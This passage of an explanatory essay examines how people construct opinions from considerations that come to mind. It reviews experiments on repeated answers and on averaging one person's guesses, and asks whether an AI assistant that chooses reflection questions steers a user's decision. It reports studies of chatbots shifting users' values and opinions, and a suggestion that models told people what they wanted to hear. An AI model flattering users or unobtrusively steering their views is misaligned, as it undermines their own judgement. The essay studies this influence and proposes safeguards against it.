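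The students took 2.9 seconds per answer in the first round, 2.0 in the second and 1.9 in the last. This suggests that they did not search their memories afresh every time, though getting used to the task could explain some of the difference. Their average confidence barely changed, from 76.4 to 77.9.

The averages also hint that earlier rounds influenced later ones. Students gave the same answer in all seven rounds on about 90 percent of the subjects. Since they repeated their first answer only 94 percent of the time overall, they must have repeated it about 40 percent of the time on the rest. Independent samples from an unchanging pool would give at least 49 percent, even if the pool were evenly split. Some students probably switched from their first answer and then stuck to the new one. The published figures are rounded, so I wouldn't put much weight on this.

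Koriat and Adiv accept that repeated answers are not independent, and that people may repeat answers because they feel sure of them. They therefore compared students using only the first round, when nobody had an earlier answer to remember. Students who gave the majority's answer had an average confidence of 78 and took 2.9 seconds, while those who disagreed had an average of 62 and took 3.9 seconds. The pattern was similar among the more liberal and the more conservative students.

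The model predicts this if people's pools of considerations overlap a lot, because those who disagree with the majority will often have drawn an untypical sample. People may also hesitate to express an unpopular view, even to a computer. But that doesn't so easily explain why students were slower and less sure when they departed from their own usual answers.

I think the experiment is fairly good evidence that people sample considerations when they first answer, but weak evidence that later rounds add new samples. Koriat and Adiv also replaced two students whose answers never varied. These two were the most likely to be looking up stored opinions, though keeping them would hardly have changed the averages.

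If the model is right, the nurse could also learn from how confidently she answers. When a person gives two conflicting answers, Koriat and Adiv expect them to be more likely to repeat the more confident one if asked a third time, although they had too few observations to test this. A confident yes on Monday and a hesitant no on Tuesday would suggest that her pool of considerations favours going. But confidence only reflects how well the sampled considerations agree. If lunch at her mother's on Sunday brings up only reasons to stay, she could give a very confident answer that is still untypical.

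### Averaging one person's guesses

Researchers can more directly measure the benefit of asking again when a question has a correct answer. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general knowledge questions twice, without warning them that they would be asked again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess, and waiting before asking again increased the gain.

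Averaging helps when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 100 and someone guesses 110 and then 120, the average is off by 15, which is no better than picking one of the guesses at random. If the second guess is 80 instead, the average is off by 5. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get guesses on opposite sides more often by having people argue against their first guess.

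They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students then guessed again. The others looked at their first guess and assumed it was wrong. They thought of reasons why, decided whether these meant it was too early or too late, and made a new guess. The table shows how much closer the average of the two guesses was to the true date than the first guess alone.

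| First guess averaged with | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's plain second guess | 0.3 percentage points | 7.9 percent |
| The same person's guess after assuming an error | 4.1 percentage points | 13.6 percent |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 percentage points | 17.6 percent |

On average, arguing with yourself improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking somebody else did, but about a quarter of the students who tried it became less accurate.

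The advantage of the special instruction is disputed. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that students who were simply asked to guess again repeated their first guess exactly in 20 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those given the instruction. Under a measure of accuracy that did not depend on these repeats, the difference between the groups disappeared. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig conceded that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. But they saw no reason to remove the effect of repeats, since the instruction was meant to overcome people's reluctance to change an answer. That seems reasonable to me if the aim is to find out whether the instruction works in practice. Both sides agree that averaging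 one person's guesses improves accuracy.

A much larger set of guesses comes from a competition that a Dutch casino chain ran at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many objects were in a large champagne glass, and those who came closest shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

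Averaging a person's own guesses helped, but not very much. Even averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from two people. Part of that benefit came from people learning to guess better. Without that learning, the equivalent number of people was about 1.5.

The formula for correlated ratings explains the limit. Van Dolder and van den Assem separated each person's lasting tendency to guess too high or too low from the random variation between that person's guesses. The lasting tendency had about twice the variance of the random part, so it accounted for two-thirds of the total variance in guesses. The correlation between one person's guesses, c, is therefore about 0.67, and unlimited guesses from one person are worth 1/c, or about 1.5, independent guesses.

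Averaging a person's two guesses reduced error more when the guesses were further apart in time. When people entered both guesses at once, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30 percent. But people chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Steegen and colleagues (2014) preregistered a replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment and found no benefit from waiting.

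### Opinions without a right answer

Herzog and Hertwig recommended their method only for estimates and predictions of quantities. If the nurse rates the move 6 on Monday and 3 on Sunday, nobody can look up the true figure to check whether the average, 4.5, is closer.

If we take the balance of her present pool as the standard, though, the arithmetic is the same, and her own ratings may be more useful than the casino results suggest. A person who always guesses too low about the champagne glass is making a mistake, but a nurse who always rates the move lower than her colleagues would may just care more about her mother. When the aim is to learn her own view, we want to measure the lasting differences between people, so asking her again should be better than asking somebody else. Her answers still share some error for other reasons, such as always thinking about the job at the same time of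 day.

Researchers have found ways to define a correct answer for some matters of taste. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Müller-Trede and colleagues investigated whether other people's opinions could help someone judge their own tastes. According to IESE, a business school, participants in one study watched clips from short films and predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, which they watched and rated a week later. Averages of other participants' judgments predicted a person's enjoyment accurately. Later enjoyment is a sensible standard for films, and it resembles the one Wilson and colleagues used for posters. But it works only when a person can have the experience and then report on it. The nurse can find out how she feels about the new city only by moving there, and then she can never learn how she would have felt if she had stayed.

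*A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste* (Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda, 2022) tested something closer to averaging within one person. Participants rated how much they liked various paintings or pieces of music, then estimated how much the average person would like them. The average of the two ratings predicted other participants' liking more accurately than the first rating alone, mainly because it was less extreme, and a moderate guess about a stranger is rarely very wrong. If the nurse averaged her own view with her estimate of what most nurses think, the result might predict her colleagues' opinions better but be a less accurate description of her own.

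She can't average her answers into a decision, because she must either take the job or not. She can average ratings of how much she wants to go, or decide which of her answers to trust. The evidence on factual questions favours averaging. In *Think Twice and Then* (2014), Herzog and Hertwig showed 285 students their own two answers to questions such as what percentage of the world's adults can read, and asked them for a final answer. The students combined their answers more often when the two were further apart. When they used another method, such as picking the answer that seemed better, they were no more accurate than the plain average.

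### When asking changes the answer

Asking the nurse about the job may change her pool of considerations, though we have so far assumed that it doesn't. The number of objects in the champagne glass stays the same however often people guess, but Downing, Judd and Brauer reported in 1992 that people's attitudes became more extreme when they expressed them repeatedly.

Larger samples alone do not explain why the views of Tesser's students became more extreme after a few minutes' thought. Likewise, if the nurse's ratings climb from 5 to 6 over a fortnight, something besides the sample size has probably changed. She may recall last night's reasons more easily because she has just used them, or she may remember saying she was keen and take that as a reason in itself.

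Repetition can also make people more certain. Koriat and Adiv cite experiments in which people who reported an attitude several times became surer of it than people who reported it once, apparently because the attitude came to mind more easily. In their own experiment, certainty rose by only 1.5 points out of 100 over seven rounds. But the students could only answer yes or no, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone's views had become more extreme. They also had just a few seconds for each subject, while the nurse would be thinking about one subject for much longer.

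Asking many similar questions instead of repeating one can change how people decide. *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb, Wall and colleagues, 2022) tracked what people looked at during long series of choices. In one study, 300 people chose 32 times between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. They had to move the mouse over a box to see each amount or delay. They opened about nine boxes for the first choice and five for the last, and increasingly compared the options on one feature at a time.

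Whether people compared delays or amounts depended partly on the unit used for the delays. When the screen gave delays in hours, so that two days appeared as 48 hours, people increasingly compared the delays during the first 16 choices. When it gave them in days, people increasingly compared the amounts. They were also less patient when they saw hours, although the choices were otherwise almost identical.

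In another study, Li and colleagues tracked the eyes of 70 people as they made 20 choices among laptops that differed in price, screen size and four other features. Participants looked at 77 percent of the information for the first choice and 61 percent for the last, and concentrated on fewer features as they went on. The researchers then estimated how much each person valued each feature, and used the estimates to predict a separate choice among six laptops. The predictions were best when they used only the first six of the 20 answers, or only the first three if people had made the separate choice beforehand.

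These people had found an efficient way to get through the task, so their later answers reflected that method as well as their preferences. They had not begun to answer at random, since in the study of money their consistency on repeated choices did not change over the course of the task. A researcher who checked only for consistency would therefore have missed the problem.

The harm was less clear outside the laboratory. In a survey of 1,308 people, answers to a series of 20 questions about money predicted choices in a similar task best after seven to nine questions. But when Li and colleagues used such answers to predict habits like smoking and flossing, or the credit scores of another group, accuracy levelled off after six or seven questions and did not clearly decline. The questions in the series also became progressively harder, which may have contributed to the decline in accuracy at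 predicting choices. Because all these people had the facts on the screen, the studies are evidence about how people weigh considerations, not which ones they recall.

If the nurse had to weigh salary against distance from home in 20 questions, she might likewise begin by picturing each life and end by comparing salaries. Her later answers would be quick and consistent, but she would learn less from them about whether to move.

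A few well-separated attempts on different sorts of day are therefore likely to help her more than a long run of similar ones. She could ask herself once after a bad shift, once after lunch at her mother's, and once on an ordinary morning. To keep the attempts independent, she should not look at her earlier answers, but Franklin advises keeping all the reasons in view. She could do both by starting a fresh sheet each time and laying the sheets side by side only at the end. The sheets would still contain only what she knows now, so she might learn more from a weekend in the new city, if she can spare one.

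## Whether an assistant that chooses the questions chooses the view

When the nurse fills a sheet with her own reasons, she decides what to think about next. If she talks the job over with an AI assistant, the assistant makes many of those decisions for her, even if it never gives an opinion. The argument that it thereby chooses her view has three premises:

- People build a view from the considerations that come to mind when they need one.
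- Questions affect which considerations come to mind.
- When an assistant helps someone reflect, it chooses most of the questions.

Research on surveys and memory supports the premises that people form attitudes from a sample of considerations and that questions affect which considerations come to mind, though both premises have exceptions. How much control the assistant has over a user's view depends on those exceptions, on how often users change the subject, and on what they would have thought about without any help.

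### Four neutral questions

Suppose a man is wondering whether to leave his office job and train as a teacher. He has a large pool of equally weighted considerations, 60 percent in favour and 40 percent against. If each one in favour counts as +1 and each one against as −1, the average of the pool is 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2.

The assistant asks what he would enjoy about teaching, how he would manage on a trainee's income, how he would feel about marking in the evenings, and what he would miss about his present colleagues. None of these questions contains an argument for or against teaching. But if the question about enjoyment makes him think of a reason in favour, and each of the others makes him think of a reason against, the balance of those four considerations is (1 − 3) / 4, or −0.5.

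He will probably think of other things as well. If two more considerations come to mind without prompting, and they favour teaching as often as his pool does, each adds 0.2 on average:

expected balance = (1 − 3 + 2 × 0.2) / 6 ≈ −0.27

The considerations he thought of himself have roughly halved the skew towards staying put, but he would need ten of them to bring the expected balance back to zero.

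He also cannot lean towards teaching after this conversation. If both of his own thoughts favour it, which happens 36 percent of the time, he has three reasons on each side. Otherwise he leans against it. If six considerations had come to mind at random, he would have leaned towards teaching 54 percent of the time and against it 18 percent of the time.

The example probably overstates the questions' influence. When the assistant asks about a trainee's income, the man might instead remember that he has nearly paid off his mortgage. If each question had a one in five chance of bringing up a reason on the unexpected side, the expected balance would be about −0.13. The assistant could influence his view without intending to, since a conscientious careers adviser might well ask about money, workload and colleagues.

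### People who have made up their minds or change the subject

The argument is weakest for people with settled views. Wood pointed out that someone who can recall plenty of relevant information draws on a fairly constant source, even if the situation makes parts of it more salient. Many users may believe they are in this position. The people in the *Reflecti-Mate* study were all in the middle of a big life decision, yet their median rating of how clear they were about it was 4 out of 5. But the nurse would have given a high rating on Monday and a different answer on Sunday. In surveys, earlier questions most affected people who cared about an issue and had mixed beliefs about it, which probably describes many people who want help with a decision.

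Users can also change the subject. The man might say that he doesn't mind marking and would rather talk about the long holidays. An experiment in *Can Questions Lead to Change?* (Healing and Bavelas, 2011) gives some idea of how often people do this. It also comes closest to testing the whole argument directly, though it used a human interviewer instead of an AI assistant.

Sixteen students each had one minute to study five cards with complicated patterns. Each then wrote a description from memory, and a stranger used it to pick out the cards from a set of 30. The strangers found only about two of the five. An interviewer then spent five to ten minutes asking each student about the result. The interviewer asked eight students about their own actions, such as whether they had managed their time efficiently, and the other eight about the circumstances, such as what effect the time limit had.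 The task was difficult and the students could have done it better, so both sets of questions had truthful answers.

Afterwards, the students answered in writing an open question about what had caused the mistakes, which favoured neither kind of cause. Those who had talked about their own actions gave about three personal causes for every external one, and the other group gave roughly the reverse. A week later, the first group's ratio was much the same, but the other group's had fallen to about three external causes for every two personal ones.

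During the interviews, students rarely brought up the kind of cause that the questions left out. When one did, the interviewer acknowledged it and returned to her own questions. A user who is free to raise any topic may still rarely raise those the assistant's questions leave out, particularly if the assistant shows no interest in them.

This is suggestive evidence from a very small experiment. By the second week, only the difference in personal causes was statistically significant. Healing knew what the experiment was for, conducted the interviews herself, and classified most of the answers. Some of her questions were less neutral than the man's, since "What kept you from succeeding at the task?" assumes that something did. The students were explaining a disappointing score, so the experiment didn't test whether such questions would change a decision. When they repeated the task, the students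 who had discussed their own actions improved by about half a card more than the others, but a difference that small could easily be chance in groups of eight.

### The topic the assistant left out

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested what people do with a topic an assistant has not asked about. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each task had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left to the user. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and users could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

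Half the participants received a recommendation immediately. The others first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers. Each participant completed three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a fixed requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the user could install personally, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The table shows how often participants accepted the faulty recommendations and how often they pointed out the mistake.

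| Where the mistake was | Accepted the paragraph | Named the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any part, no questions asked | 57 percent | 38 percent |
| A part the assistant had asked about | 72 percent | 23 percent |
| The part it had not asked about | 59 percent | 37 percent |

People treated the part the assistant had left out almost exactly as they would have without any questions, but they became less careful about the parts they had discussed. They accepted 60 percent of whole recommendations with a mistake in a part they had discussed and 43 percent of those with a mistake elsewhere.

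These results offer little reassurance about topics that an assistant leaves out, because every recommendation contained a paragraph on all three parts. People could still see the missing topic on the screen when they made up their minds. In a conversation made up only of questions, nothing reminds the nurse of the pay if the assistant never mentions it.

The questions made people more passive overall. Those who had answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not, and felt less need to double-check it. They also asked for changes to suit their own preferences less often, in 11 percent of cases compared with 19 percent, though this may be because the assistant had already given them what they wanted.

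Zheng and colleagues cannot separate the effect of asking a question from the effect of personalising the answer. Paragraphs on the discussed topics followed the user's own choices, while the remaining paragraph followed a random choice. People may therefore have accepted the discussed paragraphs with little scrutiny because those paragraphs suited them better. The tasks were also imaginary, so a wrong choice had no practical consequences for the participants.

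### A thinking partner that gives no advice

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. These dilemmas were closer to the nurse's, and one was about a better-paid job in another city. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well 19 short descriptions of people with different values fitted them.

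Participants wrote about the first dilemma without AI. Before writing about the second, three groups spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner, without recommending an action or arguing for any values. A control group read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then wrote about the third dilemma without AI.

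After the conversations, participants gave relatively more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and less to social ones, such as security and care for others. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of it came from values related to personal success. Social values ranked lower because participants rated success higher, not because they reported caring much less about others.

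By the end of the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the groups no longer differed reliably. Roughly a third of that convergence happened because the control group also moved towards personal values. So the effect of the conversation faded quickly, though perhaps less completely than the comparison suggests.

A temporary shift could still matter to someone who makes a decision while it lasts. If the nurse phones the recruiter right after talking with the assistant, it makes little difference that her priorities would have returned to normal by that evening. She may also remember what she told him and defend it.

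This experiment is evidence about thinking partners in general more than about their questions. Participants began every conversation by asking for the main things to weigh, so the models supplied considerations as well as asking about them. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time to think could have caused some of the change. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift in values changed their advice.

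Participants rated all three models favourably, but their ratings did not reliably predict how much their values had changed. People who cannot tell that a conversation has influenced them will find it hard to correct for that influence.

Warnings may help people resist an AI that is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who saw a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their beliefs gained some protection. But Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warnings made no difference to people writing with a deliberately biased assistant. Questions that express no opinion are probably harder still to discount, because a user can correct for a topic the assistant left out only by thinking of it, and by then it is no longer missing from the sample.

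### Two assistants that only ask questions

*Reflecti-Mate* separates questions from arguments by using two agents that only ask questions. Its 128 participants were considering a real decision, such as whether to change jobs, have a child or move to a new city. They first wrote down their thoughts without help, then answered at least ten questions from one of the agents. The agents ran on the same language model and had the same aims but chose their questions differently.

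The adaptive agent sorts what a person has written into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It gives each category a score:

score = number of separate thoughts + number of supporting details

If the nurse had written three thoughts about the pay, the rent and the night shifts, with four supporting details in all, outside circumstances would score 7. One remark about missing her friends, with no supporting details, would give feelings and values a score of 1, and past experience would score 0. The agent might then use a prepared question about past experience or ask her to say more about her friends. The baseline agent also had instructions to look for neglected topics, but it kept no scores and chose each question from the conversation so far.

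People who talked to the adaptive agent used less analytical language than the baseline group, by about half a standard deviation, and somewhat more emotional and intuitive language. Both groups talked to the same language model, so how an agent chooses and words its questions can change what people talk about. In the adaptive group, 72 percent agreed that the questions had helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent in the baseline group.

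The study also describes the baseline agent as pushing everyone towards the same analytical style. For instance, people who started out writing emotionally used far less emotional language after talking to it. But the published effect sizes suggest a similar drop with the adaptive agent. Some drop is likely regardless of the agent, because people whose first piece of writing was unusually emotional will tend to be closer to average in the next. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence of the baseline agent's effect.

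Even that difference is weak evidence of how participants viewed their decisions, which the researchers did not measure. A question such as "What are your gut feelings?" prompts emotional words, and someone can answer it at length without becoming any more or less inclined to move. Ten participants across both groups complained about getting only questions or said they had expected advice.

### What would have come to mind anyway

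The fair standard for judging the assistant's questions is what the man would have thought about if nobody had asked him anything, rather than his pool, which has been the standard so far. He would not have drawn a representative sample from that pool without the assistant either. He might have just seen a news report about teachers leaving the profession, or spent the afternoon in a dreadful meeting at his office.

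Suppose that after the news report, 70 percent of the considerations that come to mind unprompted are against teaching. Without the assistant, his expected balance is −0.4. If the assistant asks the original four questions and he adds two thoughts of his own, his expected balance is (1 − 3 − 0.8) / 6, or about −0.47. The questions look badly skewed compared with his pool, but they hardly change the view he would have reached without them.

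Suppose the assistant asks three questions that bring up reasons for teaching and one that brings up a reason against. His expected balance becomes (3 − 1 − 0.8) / 6, which is +0.2, the same as his pool, so the one-sided questions have cancelled out the effect of the news. To do this on purpose, an assistant would need to know a lot about him, including the balance of his pool, which he doesn't know himself. The adaptive agent does something similar, to a modest extent, when it reads what people have written and asks about what is missing. But it balances kinds of thought, so it could cover feelings, circumstances and experience and still elicit only reasons against.

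This comparison weakens the argument that assistants are a special danger, but assistants still differ in one important way. News, moods and bad meetings vary from day to day and person to person, so some of their effects cancel out. A few AI models talk to enormous numbers of people. If a model tends to ask everyone who is thinking of teaching about money, marking and losing colleagues, the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

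Rahman and colleagues found some evidence of such uniformity. In conversations about the same dilemma, a model's replies to different people had an average similarity score of nearly 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The participants' own messages scored only about 0.5. Models from three companies also shifted people's values in much the same direction. The opening message was the same in every conversation, which must have made the replies more alike.

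### Deliberative polls as a standard

A process that people already regard as fair might serve as the standard if neither a neutral set of questions nor unprompted recall is satisfactory. One candidate is the *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then survey the participants again. The change in their answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

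Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared the influence of chatbots with that of four American polls of this kind. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of 65 proposals about voting, energy, taxes, benefits and the design of chatbots. Three quarters then discussed the topic with one of six AI models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinions again.

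On average, opinions moved in the directions deliberation had moved them. The relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the proposals about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

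But the chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans practically unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do, but they did not test this.

Moving in the same direction is a fairly weak requirement. A chatbot could produce the same average change as a deliberative poll while raising quite different considerations and misleading some of its users. The conversations also included facts and arguments, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of questions alone. Deliberative polls have a selection problem too, because someone has to decide what goes into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can make that choice from a "view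 from nowhere".

Deliberative polls set as their standard what people think after learning more. This may differ from the balance of what they now remember. The standard makes sense for public policy but is harder to apply to the nurse, since no group of citizens has deliberated about whether she should leave her mother.

### The missing experiment

The studies differ in how well they separate the choice of questions from everything else in a conversation.

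| Study | What differed between groups | What researchers measured | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing and Bavelas | Focus of an interviewer's questions | Explanations of a poor score | Assumptions within the questions |
| *Reflecti-Mate* | How an agent chose its questions | Kinds of language | Differences in wording |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether the assistant asked, and about what | Acceptance of recommendations | Personalised recommendations |
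| Rahman and colleagues | Conversation or fixed text | Value priorities | Suggested considerations, extra time |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Topic of conversation | Opinions on policy | Facts and arguments |

Other research on AI and opinion also mixes questions with arguments, or leaves questions out. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with chatbots whose most common tactic was to ask probing questions such as "What are your thoughts on ...?" Among people who changed their minds, these questions preceded the change 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for logical arguments. The similar percentages don't establish that questions are almost as effective as arguments, because the chatbots used both and the figures exclude people who never changed their minds. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing either benefits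 or harms could shift opinions, particularly among people who knew little about the topic. Those summaries gave people the content to consider, whereas people answering a plain question have to supply it from memory.

No published experiment seems to have given people assistants that differed only in the topics they asked about and then measured what those people thought about their own decision. The survey experiments on women's rights and abortion came close, but they did not involve a conversation in which people could raise topics themselves.

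Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write equally neutral questions on a dozen topics, assign four of them at random to each person, and ask how far the person leaned each way before the conversation, right after it, and a week later. If the effect were about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the shift in values after talking to a thinking partner, an experiment with two groups of about 100 people each would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A smaller effect could still matter across millions of users, but finding it would take a much larger experiment.

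### A building code for questions

In 1999, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for preferences. They argued that measuring a preference is often more like architecture than archaeology, because people construct the preference while they answer instead of retrieving one they already had. A real building code lets people choose what sort of house they want but rules out known ways of building a bad one. The researchers wanted similar guidelines to prevent common faults in how people construct preferences, and thought the guidelines should depend on the purpose.

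What an assistant's questions should bring to mind also depends on their purpose. A pollster who wants to predict an election should try to reproduce whatever will be on voters' minds when they vote, including the previous night's news. The man thinking about teaching wants a decision he will still be content with in five years, so the news should count for much less.

One possible rule is that users name their own topics before the assistant asks anything. If the man began by listing ten considerations at his pool's rate, the original four questions would leave his expected balance at zero instead of −0.27. He would also have a record of what he thought before the conversation. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's priorities beforehand or some time later for a similar reason. In *Reflecti-Mate*, everyone wrote down their thoughts first, so the study cannot show whether this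 protects them. Whatever happened that day could also skew the list, and experiments on query order suggest that the reasons people think of first may have an advantage.

Covering both sides equally makes people look more undecided than they are. If two of the assistant's questions raise reasons for teaching and two raise reasons against, the man's expected balance is 0.4 / 6, or about +0.07, which is closer to his pool than before. But someone whose pool is 90 percent in favour, with a balance of +0.8, would end up at only about +0.27. The assistant also still chooses which side comes first, and in the experiment on candidates for mayor, the order made a large difference even when people gave two reasons for each candidate.

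Covering both sides may also make people's views less useful for predicting what they will do. Glasman and Albarracín combined results from 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 people and found that attitudes predicted later behaviour better when people had considered one-sided rather than two-sided information. A person who has seen both sides may act less predictably because the choice is close, so this isn't necessarily an argument for one-sided questions.

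Many experiments have used random order to measure the effect of order, but randomising does not protect an individual from that effect. Randomising which topics come up has the same limitation. If an assistant could pick four considerations at random from the man's pool, users in his position would get an average balance of +0.2, but 18 percent of them would still get a set at least as discouraging as the original one. In practice the assistant can pick only from a list that someone has written. If it used topics the man had named himself, he would at least have chosen what was on the list.

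Asking on separate days could help if the effect of a conversation fades as quickly as Rahman and colleagues found. But in Healing and Bavelas's experiment, some of the effect remained a week later, perhaps because the students had written down their explanations right after the interview. An assistant could encourage the nurse to wait until the next day before settling on an answer. It should also ask about different topics next time, since asking about her evenings every Sunday would repeat the skew. Researchers have tested time gaps with factual guesses, but apparently not with an assistant's reflection questions.

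An assistant could show people what it has not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest telling users which parts of a recommendation the earlier questions settled and which still rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to check it, and they have not tested any version of the idea. A list of neglected topics would be another set of cues chosen by the assistant.

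Asking the user what is missing would avoid that problem, though the wording matters here too. Healing and Bavelas describe an experiment by John Heritage and colleagues (2007) in which doctors asked patients whether there was either "anything else" or "something else" they wanted to discuss. Patients who heard "something" raised significantly more concerns. An assistant could end its conversation with the nurse by asking whether there is something else about the move that they have not discussed.
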